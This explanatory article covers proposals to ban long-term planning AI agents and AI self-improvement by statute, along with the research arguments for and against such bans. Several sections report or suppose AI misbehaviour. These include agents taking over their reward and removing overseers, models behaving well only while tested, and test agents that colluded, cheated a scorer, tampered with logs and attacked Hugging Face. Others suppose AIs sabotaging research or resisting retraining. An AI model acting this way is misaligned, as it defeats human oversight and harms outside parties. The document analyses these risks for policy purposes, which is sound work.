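# Proposals to prohibit long-term planning agents and AI self-improvement by statute

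## What would be banned, and where the proposals stand

Since 2024, researchers, campaigners and members of the US Congress have proposed laws that would ban two kinds of AI development. One is building long-term planning agents, AI systems that choose plans by estimating how well each would serve a goal over a long period. The other is self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. These proposals would apply to development itself, whereas most existing AI law covers how companies use finished systems or what they must tell the public about them.

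The case against long-term planning agents comes from *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a three-page article in *Science*. It proposed that governments stop developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind, arguing that tests would probably miss the danger. Its co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known computer scientists in the field. Six months later ControlAI, a London campaign group, published *A Narrow Path*, a plan that would outlaw AI that improves AI. Congress took up the subject in earnest only in September 2026. That summer a group of OpenAI agents had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Senator Bernie Sanders cited the attack when he announced his bill, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

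### Agents, reward and horizon

An AI agent is a system that takes actions as well as answering questions. Suppose a bakery owner gives an AI system access to the shop's email, supplier accounts and bank balance, and asks it to raise this year's profit. The system reads the accounts, orders flour from a cheaper mill, watches for complaints, changes a price, and continues for months without anyone dictating each step. A chatbot that only gave the owner pricing tips would not count as an agent. The distinction is blurry in practice, since the same model can do either job depending on the software around it.

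Many agents get their skills from reinforcement learning. During training, the system tries out actions, a program scores the results with a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the system to make actions that led to high scores more likely. For the bakery, the reward could be profit in dollars. This method is convenient because nobody has to write down the rules of running a bakery, but it also means that nobody has specified what the system may not do to make a profit.

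The horizon is how far ahead the training or the planning counts consequences. Developers often set it with a discount factor, a number γ a little below 1 that shrinks each later reward. If r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later and so on, the system learns to make this sum as large as it can:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

If one step is one day and γ is 0.9, a dollar of profit ten days away counts for 35 cents and a dollar at the end of the year counts for practically nothing, so the system has no reason to spend money on a second oven. Raising γ slightly, to 0.999, makes the year-end dollar count for about 69 cents, and the oven may well be worth buying.

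People also measure horizons in clock time or in the time a human would need for the same task. These measures can differ widely. An agent might take several hundred steps in ten minutes on a job that would take an accountant a week. A law that sets a horizon therefore has to specify the unit.

Cohen and colleagues worry about the long end of this scale, where a system that expects people to withhold its reward one day has an incentive to get them out of the way first. They are particularly concerned about agents that plan over long periods far more effectively than humans do, which, as things stand, would not include the bakery manager.

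### Training, compute and self-improvement

A model is the trained part of an AI system and consists of a very large set of numbers. A training run produces those numbers from data, usually over weeks or months on thousands of chips. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations the run uses, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part.

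Lawmakers like to measure the operations used in training because this gives them a specific number to put in a bill. The House version of Sanders's bill covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. An earlier Senate bill sets its threshold at more than 10²⁶, according to Congress Docket. A good data-centre chip in 2023 could perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and at that rate would need 317 years to reach 10²⁵. Ten thousand such chips would need about twelve days at full speed, but longer in practice because chips are often idle until data arrives.

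Few companies can pay for this. Those that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) describes frontier models as "the largest and most powerful" AI systems, and everyday usage is not much more exact.

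Fine-tuning is a shorter and much cheaper round of training that follows the main run and changes how an existing model behaves. A developer can fine-tune a general model into a legal assistant, or into a better agent. The Standard reports that the pause in the House bill would also cover fine-tuning, barring developers from training, modifying or fine-tuning covered systems until a new federal department had its rules in place.

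Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which then build better ones. Ro Khanna, the Democrat who represents Silicon Valley in the House, described it on television as "AI that can train itself" and accepted that nobody has the capability yet, according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote on 30 November 2026 that models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention but could become capable of it "in the near future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

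A weaker form of AI self-improvement is already ordinary practice. Amodei writes in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models write most of the code at major AI companies. The Straits Times reports that in November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Anyone drafting a ban on self-improvement therefore has to decide whether to forbid only the full recursive loop or also AI assistance in AI research. If Khanna and Amodei are right, the narrower ban would stop nothing that companies do today, while the broader one would stop much of their daily work.

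### Prohibition and the alternatives to it

A statutory prohibition makes an act illegal whether or not it causes harm. A developer would break the law by training a forbidden system, even if nobody ever ran it.

A disclosure duty is much lighter. The developer may build what it likes, provided that it publishes its safety plans or reports its accidents. Under a licence, the activity is illegal until an authority has reviewed and approved the particular case, which is how most countries treat new medicines. Amodei asked for something close to this in his June essay. He called the existing transparency laws insufficient and wanted government to block or reverse the release of frontier models that fail high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). That would still leave the developer free to build the model. Only a law requiring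 a licence to train a system, not just to release it, addresses systems that are dangerous before anyone sells them.

Companies also have their own policies, which last only as long as the companies want them to. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* lists some of these promises. Meta and OpenAI both said in 2025 that they would stop development if their systems outran their ability to operate them safely, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Sanders says none of them has taken meaningful steps to back up these promises. He has a bill to promote, but voluntary policies are weak even when a company acts in good faith. In November, Amodei recommended waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop its successors. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic adopted a 14-day delay and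 said it might lengthen it over time, but no regulator could object if the company shortened it instead.

Real laws mix these forms. California can fine a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework, which gives a voluntary policy some legal force. Several American proposals are prohibitions that would end on a set date or once a regulator is established.

### The proposals

Six proposals account for most of the debate. Two had reached Congress as formal bills by the end of September 2026. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the older one, and the latest action listed in Legisletter's *S. 2938* is its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025. Sanders wrote the newer one with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Khanna announced a third bill on 28 September 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Citing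 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) gives its name.

| Date | Proposal | From | What it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 April 2024 | *Science* article | Cohen and colleagues | Forbid the building of sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and control the resources for building them |
| October 2024 | *A Narrow Path* | ControlAI | Forbid AI that improves AI, AI that can break out of its environment, and AI whose behaviour nobody can predict or limit in advance |
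| 29 September 2025 | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Hawley | Forbid deployment of very large systems unless the developer complies with a federal testing programme |
| 23–24 September 2026 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | Sanders and Casar | Ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new department has rules |
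| 28 September 2026 (announced) | Human Control Over AI Act | Khanna | Ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist |
| 30 November 2026 | "Speed limit" on self-improvement | Amodei | Make developers wait 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build its successors |

The bills do not fit the two categories exactly. The Sanders–Casar bill targets "artificial superintelligence". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' one-page summary, defines this as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Khanna supports the bill and, according to IANS, has said that it would specifically target recursive self-improving AI. The summary does not list this, but The Standard reports that the bill would restrict systems that could help create superintelligence, which may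 be what he meant.

### The law in December 2026

No country or US state appears to have banned either long-term planning agents or AI self-improvement. The closest existing laws regulate frontier developers by other means:

- The European Union's AI Act does ban a list of practices, such as social scoring, but for the most capable general-purpose models it requires developers to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.
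- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state and send it regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.
- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

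Under all three, a developer could now build a highly capable planning agent or hand its research over to its own models, though it would have to file paperwork and, in Europe, reduce risks.

Federal policy leans against prohibition. According to The Standard, Executive Order 14409 rejects what it calls overly burdensome regulation and rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released, though it includes some national security measures. An executive order only directs federal agencies, so a statute would override it. But President Trump would have to sign that statute, or Congress would have to pass it over his veto.

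The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 changed control of Congress but did not remove that obstacle. Democrats won both the House and the Senate, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026), which relied on race calls by the Associated Press, and AP's own *Democrats win the US House and Senate*. Any bill that has not passed will lapse when the new Congress opens in January 2027, so the Hawley and Sanders–Casar bills will have to be reintroduced, with new numbers and committee referrals. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and an original backer of the House bill, wants a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence at the top of her party's agenda "on day 1", The Standard reports.

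Committee chairs can give such bills a hearing. The House sent the Casar bill to its Oversight Committee, which the Democrat Robert Garcia expects to chair from January. Enactment would be harder. NPR reports that Trump told an interviewer before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto", though he added that "at some point we'll probably make deals". Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, and the Democrats are well short of that even after gaining seven Senate seats.

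In October AI companies also produced a competing draft federal bill, which would override some state AI laws and let the government block dangerous models only when catastrophic harm is imminent. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, points out that this is the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted, according to Common Dreams. He doubts the company will campaign for the stronger rules in Amodei's essay.

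Unless Trump changes his mind, a federal ban looks unlikely before his term ends in January 2029, and what Democrats draft in 2027 and 2028 may matter more for the next president than for him. Barack Obama has already told the party's 2028 presidential candidates they should have a "clear plan" on AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026).

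## Deciding whether to prohibit these systems instead of testing them

Governments usually let companies build risky products but require them to pass tests before they are sold, such as clinical trials for drugs and crash tests for cars. The argument for banning long-term planning agents is that testing fails when the product can recognise a test and has a reason to pass it. The argument for banning self-improvement is more about speed, and a lawmaker could accept either argument without the other.

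### The argument in *Science*

Cohen and colleagues begin with agents that learn by reinforcement learning and reach their ban in four steps:

1. A sufficiently capable agent of this kind will be very good at getting reward.
2. Over a long period, it can get the most reward by taking control of the reward itself. People who could withhold the reward or shut the agent down are then in its way.
3. An agent that recognises a test will behave well until the test is over, so testing is unlikely to reveal the danger.
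4. Developers should therefore not build such agents.

The second step is easier to see with numbers. Suppose the AI manager of the bakery gets a daily reward between 0 and 1, depending on the profit shown in a spreadsheet. Honest work earns 0.7 a day, with a 0.1% chance each day that the owner shuts the manager down. Alternatively, the manager could spend 30 days, earning nothing, on an attempt to lock the owner out and then write in a perfect profit every day. If the attempt fails, the owner shuts it down for good. With a discount factor γ, the two options are worth:

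honest work: 0.7 / (1 − 0.999γ)

successful takeover: γ³⁰ / (1 − γ)

If the discount factor γ is 0.999, honest work is worth about 350 and a successful takeover about 970, so attempting a takeover has the higher expected value whenever its chance of success is above 36%. If γ is 0.9, honest work is worth about 7, and even a takeover that is certain to succeed is worth less than 0.5. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the proposed ban targets long planning horizons.

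Cohen and colleagues say the same incentive applies to long-term planning agents in general, including those with no reward signal. An agent whose goal is to sell bread for the next ten years will sell less if someone turns it off.

Cohen and colleagues ask how inspectors carrying out the third step can find out whether a system would escape human control without giving it the opportunity. Inspectors could fake the opportunity, but Michael Cohen said in a September 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, that this would work only until an agent recognised the deception. He said that even hundreds of papers showing that it worked on the best agents of the day would not apply to the first agent able to recognise a test.

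Cohen said in the same interview that some long-term planning agents could be "not only benign but magnificent", but that nobody knows how to build those on purpose. He would relax the ban once researchers knew how, and he accepts that until then it would also stop some harmless systems.

### The theory behind it

The second step comes from an earlier theoretical paper, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022), which asks what an agent would conclude about the source of its reward. The bakery manager's reward might depend on the bakery's real profit or on the number in the spreadsheet. As long as the spreadsheet is accurate, both explanations fit everything the manager has observed. It could test them by changing the number once, and it would then learn that its reward depends on the number.

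After that, the manager would try to keep the number high and keep everyone else away from it. The chance of an interruption never falls to zero, so the manager could always use more energy and materials to reduce it. Cohen said in the interview that human extinction would be a likely side effect.

This is a startling conclusion to draw from a spreadsheet, and it depends on several assumptions. Cohen counts six in his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. In plain terms they are roughly these:

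1. The agent can think of explanations for what it observes at least as well as a person can.
2. It acts rationally under uncertainty and gathers information when that is worth the cost.
3. It does not rule out in advance that tampering with its reward signal would bring high reward.
4. Experimenting with the signal is cheap.
5. Some set of actions open to the agent would actually defeat human control.
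6. A sufficiently advanced agent would beat the people trying to stop it.

The first two are close to a definition of a capable agent. The fifth depends on the world as much as on the agent, since a society is easier to take over if it has connected its power stations and banks to AI systems. The third is the most contested. Cohen himself thinks it is much less plausible for humans, since many would refuse to enter a machine that fed them pleasant experiences. He said that nobody understands the brain well enough to explain the difference.

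The essay assigns probabilities to the assumptions and arrives at a chance of existential catastrophe above 35%. That number is alarming, but it also means the theory's lead author thinks there is a good chance that one of the assumptions fails.

The 2022 paper by Cohen and colleagues also discusses designs that might avoid the problem and the biggest concerns about each. One is imitation learning, in which a system copies human behaviour instead of pursuing a score. Another is myopia, in which the agent pursues only near-term goals. Cohen described a version in which the agent works with one person in a sealed room and pursues only the reward it gets before the door opens. Its advice reaches the outside world after that, when the agent can no longer gain from the result. He thinks developers could build this, though it would be inconvenient for a business that wants an agent to trade or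 answer email all day.

### Whether reward produces a reward-seeker

Alex Turner, who wrote his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, disputes the first step in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argues that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, and that a system need not adopt reward as its goal. Under his proposed test, a system seeks reward if it would reliably choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward.

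His example is a robot whose trainer presses a reward button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot works, its network is processing information about rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens its tendency to find rubbish and throw it away. Later the robot learns what the button does, but its training has not strengthened any tendency to press it. Pressing it would gradually turn the robot into a machine that presses buttons, so if the robot has come to value tidy rooms, it has a good reason to leave the button alone.

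Experimental evidence supports the idea that AI systems pick up goals that merely accompany the reward. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib 2024) describes an AI that was rewarded for opening locked chests in a virtual world. Keys were scarce during training, so it made sense to collect every one. When researchers put the AI in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still gathered all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. It had learned to value collecting keys at least as much as opening chests.

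One reply is that Turner's argument doesn't cover the systems at issue, because he limited it to methods that adjust a system's behaviour directly, without having the system predict the reward from each option. A system that does make those predictions and picks the plan with the highest one is built to seek reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an AI forum, cites the pseudonymous writer gwern as arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Cohen also expects competition to favour such agents, because a system that considers many possible sources of reward and follows up on what it learns should do better in a complicated world.

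Today's language models are harder to classify because they first learn to imitate human text and then go through reinforcement learning. In 2024 Cohen called them "a kind of unholy hybrid" whose strength came mostly from imitation, but developers have used far more reinforcement learning since then. Turner had not analysed this combination when he wrote his essay. He has since conceded that language models have already learned what reward is when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen existing reward-seeking thoughts. He still expects ordinary training not to produce a system that wants reward for its own sake, and points to an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead a model gradually into rewriting its own reward function, but the model almost never did so.

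Turner's objection weakens the 2022 theory more than it weakens the case for the proposed ban. An agent that wants something other than reward may still want to stay in control of its future. Turner's essay includes a remark by a fellow researcher, Quintin Pope, that an AI would probably try to control the reward button to stop people from changing its values. A manager that cared about bread, for example, would have a reason to resist an owner who planned to retrain it to sell insurance.

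It is still unsettled whether training produces goals that are stable and far-reaching enough for these concerns to matter. The chest-opening AI had a mistaken goal, but it was not planning years ahead. Lawmakers therefore have good reason to doubt that disaster is the default outcome, though this does not make a passed test more reassuring.

### What a passed test is worth

Suppose a regulator thinks that one in ten new agents of some type is dangerous, and that safe agents always pass its test. If the test catches 90% of dangerous agents, a pass lowers the chance that an agent is dangerous from 10% to about 1%. If dangerous agents usually recognise the test and behave safely during it, so that it catches only 10% of them, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9%, and the regulator learns almost nothing from it.

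Some evidence now suggests that models recognise tests. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported that awareness of being in an evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6% during an OpenAI reinforcement-learning run. The measure relied on the model's written reasoning, so it would have missed any awareness the model did not write down.

The same research tested a training method meant to reduce covert behaviour, such as secretly withholding information that the user needs. In OpenAI's o3 model, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the researchers also found that awareness of being evaluated made models less likely to act covertly, and could not rule out that this explained part of the drop.

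This is the pattern we would expect, on a small scale, if Cohen's third step is correct. It does not show that any model was hiding a plan to escape. A model may simply have learned to take extra care in situations that resemble a test, much as a driver slows down near a police car without planning a crime. The researchers could study this awareness because the model wrote its reasoning in readable language. Cohen's argument leaves out this advantage, which inspectors would lose if models stopped writing such reasoning or learned to disguise it.

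An agent might not need to recognise a test to pass it. *AI Agents Should be Regulated (2025)* points out that an agent could behave harmlessly until a set date, when its developer would already have released it. Even a perfectly realistic test before release would find nothing.

### The Hugging Face attack

The most serious case so far began in July 2026, during an OpenAI test of the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents, each of which was supposed to work in isolation. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

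In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined what the agents did. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and they spent a total of six days at OpenAI. In a summary for Redwood, Greenblatt (2026) says the agents developed a way to cheat on the evaluation within four hours, then worked together for days to make the scorer, the program that marked their work, accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. According to noze, the investigators concluded that the motive for the attack was to understand how the scorer worked.

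This is uncomfortably close to the example of the bakery manager and its spreadsheet. The agents put great effort into what measured their success, and an outside company was harmed as a result. But an evaluation score differs from the reward that shapes a model during training, and an agent may pursue a high score because it takes that to be its task. Turner's objection does not rule out such cheating, since a system can exploit a badly designed task without valuing reward for its own sake. An agent can also cheat a scorer without taking the further step in Cohen's theory, in which it removes everyone who could take its reward away.

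To choose between these explanations, someone would have to trace the behaviour to its origin. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether particular reinforcement-learning runs strengthened the misbehaviour, and that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

The incident supports both sides of the argument about testing. Hundreds of agents misbehaved during the evaluation and left a large written record, so the evaluation did expose a problem. But it did so by giving them a chance to do real damage, which is the dilemma in the *Science* paper. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so the record was not fully reliable either.

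One of the investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last one. That is a guess about future agents, but it is sensible to plan for it, because agents somewhat better at concealment would have left investigators less to find.

A failed test is excellent evidence that a system is dangerous, so regulators should want more tests. But the *Science* paper makes a convincing case that passing tests does not prove a highly capable agent safe. Its conclusion that nobody may build such an agent also requires a judgement about how likely and how bad the danger is. Lawmakers will want the ban if they put the chance of losing control at one in three but not if they put it at one in a million, and no experiment so far can show which estimate is right.

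### Speed and the loss of understanding

If AI systems improve themselves, the people responsible for checking them could fall behind, even if each new model is as well-behaved as the last. The case against self-improvement therefore applies even to agents that do not seek reward.

Suppose a safety institute needs four months to examine a new model. If the developer produces one every six months, the institute can finish before the next arrives. If AI systems doing the research cut the interval to six weeks, at least two newer models will exist by the time the institute finishes. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) notes that AI systems can work faster than people and that developers can copy them by the million, but the institute cannot expand its staff in the same way.

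*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists several dangers of such an acceleration. Regulators, courts and legislatures might lag behind, and sudden jumps in ability would leave less time to put safeguards in place. A small technical lead could also become a very large one, giving one company or government far more power than its rivals. This could happen even if the AI did everything its owner asked.

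The other concern is that people would stop understanding the AI systems they build, which they only partly understand now. Engineers know how they trained a model, but Salib notes that its goals are spread across billions of parameters and that nobody knows how to read them. If AI systems also invented the training methods, engineers could stop understanding those too, and would then have to rely on one AI system to judge whether another was safe.

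Some researchers have proposed doing roughly that on purpose, with weaker systems supervising slightly stronger ones in a chain that begins with humans. Cohen thinks this would fail with agents that seek reward, because a powerful agent that seized control could give all its supervisors the maximum reward, more than humans would offer, just for doing nothing. He is much more optimistic about supervisors that imitate people, since a chain of those would resemble an ordinary human organisation. Unlike the objection to speed, then, the objection to the chain depends on Turner being wrong.

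### Whether an AI would want a successor

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that an AI able to improve itself may have reason not to, because a more capable successor threatens the AI that makes it for the same reasons that it threatens people. If he is right, there is less reason to worry about self-improvement, which AIs are usually expected to pursue because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib uses words like "fear" and "want" for AIs, but says that these can be metaphors and that his argument only requires that AIs act as if they had goals.

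His example is an AI that was rewarded during training for making paper clips but learned to value bending metal into the right shape. It now considers training a better successor with the same reward. The successor might discover that casting clips in a mould is quicker and come to value casting instead. That would be a disaster for the first AI, since the successor would take all the metal. The first AI cannot copy its real goal into the successor because it does not know how to find that goal among its own parameters.

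Salib then asks in what order an AI would gain three abilities: to see this risk, to improve itself, and to make a successor share its goals. He thinks seeing the risk is easiest, since most people can follow the argument and GPT-4 could already explain it. Improving AI takes expert knowledge, and giving a successor the right goals is an unsolved problem. If the abilities arrive in that order, an AI will be able to improve itself while it still has good reason not to. Salib predicts that progress will level off around human ability, at least if the AIs have any influence over it.

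That last condition is the weak point. Humans now decide to train the next model, and AI systems help because people tell them to. Salib acknowledges that people could push AI past human level themselves, and he leaves aside narrower systems they might use as tools to do so. His argument implies slower progress in practice only if an AI would refuse the work or sabotage it. He considers this possible and suggests that AIs might corrupt researchers' data or add bugs to their code. Such sabotage is unlikely to reassure lawmakers, even if it prevented something worse.

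An AI could also improve itself without changing its goals much, for example by running on faster chips, though Salib thinks even this might alter its priorities. More importantly, his argument assumes that AI systems form strong goals and protect them, which is also a premise of the people he wants to reassure. Systems without such goals have no reason to avoid building successors, but if AI systems do have them, much of the case against long-term planning agents is correct. Salib still supports careful regulation of AI and wants more attention on dangers such as cyberattacks and deception.

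### Whether the loop sustains itself

The urgency of a ban on self-improvement depends partly on how strongly each generation of AI speeds up the next. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues show that this does not follow, because if each new idea is harder to find than the last, research can slow down even when machines do all of it.

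They ask when AI progress would become a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that it would keep speeding up with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. In a simplified form of their model this happens when the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

return to research × effect of better AI on research × effect of better algorithms on AI > 1

Each number is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. The first measures how much algorithms improve when research effort grows. The paper uses estimates that both have recently tripled each year, so it sets this number at 1. For the third, it measures AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and gets about 6.5. The second number must then be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index would have to make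 research about 15% more productive.

Nobody has measured that directly, so the paper estimates it roughly. Anthropic's models gained 16 points on the index between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. In a survey, Anthropic staff said the company's AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. To reach 15% per point, the staff would have had to become more than nine times as productive, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

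On these numbers the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but that result depends on which estimate of algorithmic progress is used. The paper takes its figure from a study of pretraining, the main training run, where the compute needed for a given result fell to a third each year. Its table also cites an estimate that puts the improvement across the whole process at tenfold a year. Using that figure and changing nothing else lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate and would reverse the paper's answer.

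AI systems are also getting better at research and doing more of it. Cunningham and colleagues report that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than humans 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

Other factors could slow the self-improvement loop. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and producing ideas faster does not increase the supply of chips. AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. If training a model involves two equally expensive processes and AI makes one of them free, the total cost falls by half and can fall further only if the other process improves. The paper predicts that this unevenness will cause spurts of progress, with the fastest gains in areas such as software and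 mathematics, where a machine can check the answer.

A self-improvement loop can cause problems even if it is too weak to sustain itself. The AI-assisted speed-up that METR found at Anthropic in November is compatible with everything in the economists' paper, yet it is large enough for a safety institute to notice. The paper's result is a good reason to doubt that an explosion has begun, but a poor reason to delay writing a law, since legislation can take years and the threshold may be close.

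Lawmakers could better judge how close AI self-improvement is if developers published more. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on how much AI companies spend running their own models for research, which is one of the main things needed to estimate the strength of the self-improvement loop.

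## Choosing between a permanent ban, a licence requirement and a waiting period

How long a prohibition should last depends on the reason for it. If tests cannot show that a planning agent is safe, making its developer wait three months will achieve little, because the agent can behave well for that long. A prohibition adopted for that reason has to stay in force until researchers find a better way to check such agents. If the worry is that AI systems improve faster than people can examine them, a delay may be enough.

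The table sets out four proposals. The Sanders–Casar bill takes up two rows because it combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause.

| Proposal | What triggers it | What ends it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | Building AI that people cannot control, including AI that improves AI | No set date, but the measures should hold for 20 years | National governments, later with international institutions |
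| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (the ban) | Building or deploying superintelligence | Repeal | Congress |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (the pause) | Working on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations | A new department is fully staffed and has set rules | The new department |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Building models that recursively improve themselves or change their own objectives or controls | Federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity | A new agency |
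| Amodei's waiting period | Using a powerful new model to develop its successors | 60 to 90 days pass | Nobody, unless an agency extends the wait |

The proposals differ most when the regulator does nothing, perhaps because it has no budget or director. The activity would stay illegal under either bill, but under Amodei's proposal the developer could go ahead once the waiting period ended. AI companies would therefore have a reason to help a new regulator get started under the bills, but a reason to hope for a slow one under the waiting period.

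### A ban meant to last twenty years

ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path*, has three phases. In Phase 0, Safety, countries would immediately pass laws and set up institutions to stop anyone from building AI that people cannot control. A national regulator would license the projects that remain legal. Phase 1, Stability, would add international institutions so that the bans hold despite rivalry between governments and attempts to build forbidden systems. In Phase 2, Flourishing, scientists would learn to measure intelligence properly, and engineers would learn to design AI that is safe from the start.

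ControlAI expects Phase 0 of its plan to prevent superintelligence for twenty years if governments carry it out correctly. That period is a target, and the bans would not expire when it ends. ControlAI also wants countries to agree on the measures, because it sees dangers in one country imposing them on the rest.

A commenter on the forum where ControlAI posted the plan argued that regulators cannot easily block better algorithms by watching large data centres. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given result falls each year to a third of its previous level. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁰ in ten years, which a single good chip from 2023 could perform in two days. A successful ban would slow this progress, since companies could no longer try out new algorithms at full scale. Even so, a law that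 has to work for twenty years needs limits that a regulator can tighten without new legislation each time.

Another reader suspected that the ban on AI improving AI would be too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful, and preferred rules that respond to dangers as they appear. ControlAI answered that its definition covers only a very small subset of AI activity, but a later comment noted that the definition seems to include ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system. The objection about popularity is somewhat weaker now that members of Congress are proposing similar bans, though none of these has come close to passing.

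### A permanent ban and a pause

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 and 24 September with a narrower definition of superintelligence. The first definition included any system that matched people across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. The later one requires a system to exceed human performance across most domains, according to the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a reprint of Sanders's press release.

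The two wordings could lead to opposite results. Suppose an AI system equals people at half of all mental tasks, beats them at a third and does worse at the rest. The September summary would probably have made it illegal, because it matches or exceeds people at five-sixths of the tasks. The later definition would allow it, because it does not beat people at most tasks. Today's best models already equal people at a wide range of tasks, so the first wording might have banned products that are on sale.

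The bill's other definition covers systems able to disempower humanity, even if they are not good at everything, and now also mentions destroying humanity, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Both definitions depend on what a system can do, so a developer might not know it had broken the law until training was over.

A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce the ban with help from a board of scientific advisers. It would monitor frontier systems from development onwards and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting a shutdown command. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, though this might come too late because the bill defines superintelligence partly by its ability to overthrow the federal government.

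Under the bill, individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes this as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

The pause matters more to companies now, because it applies to systems they already know how to build. It would start at once, and Stan reports that it would end when the department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. The bill would then work like a licensing law, requiring any company that built or sold advanced AI to have a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release.

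"Fully staffed" is a poor condition for ending a pause, because large agencies always have vacancies and political disputes can keep the top jobs empty for years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the Senate did not confirm its first director until July 2013. A similar delay would make a pause last three years, when some supporters may have a few months in mind. It would be better to name the posts that must be filled and the rules that must be in force before the pause ends.

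The condition could also create an incentive to write lenient rules. Trump told the United Nations in September that "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Even if Congress passed the bill over his veto, he would choose the new department's leaders, and his quickest way to end the pause would be to appoint people who would write such rules. The permanent ban would be less vulnerable because lifting it would take another act of Congress, but the same officials would decide how to enforce it.

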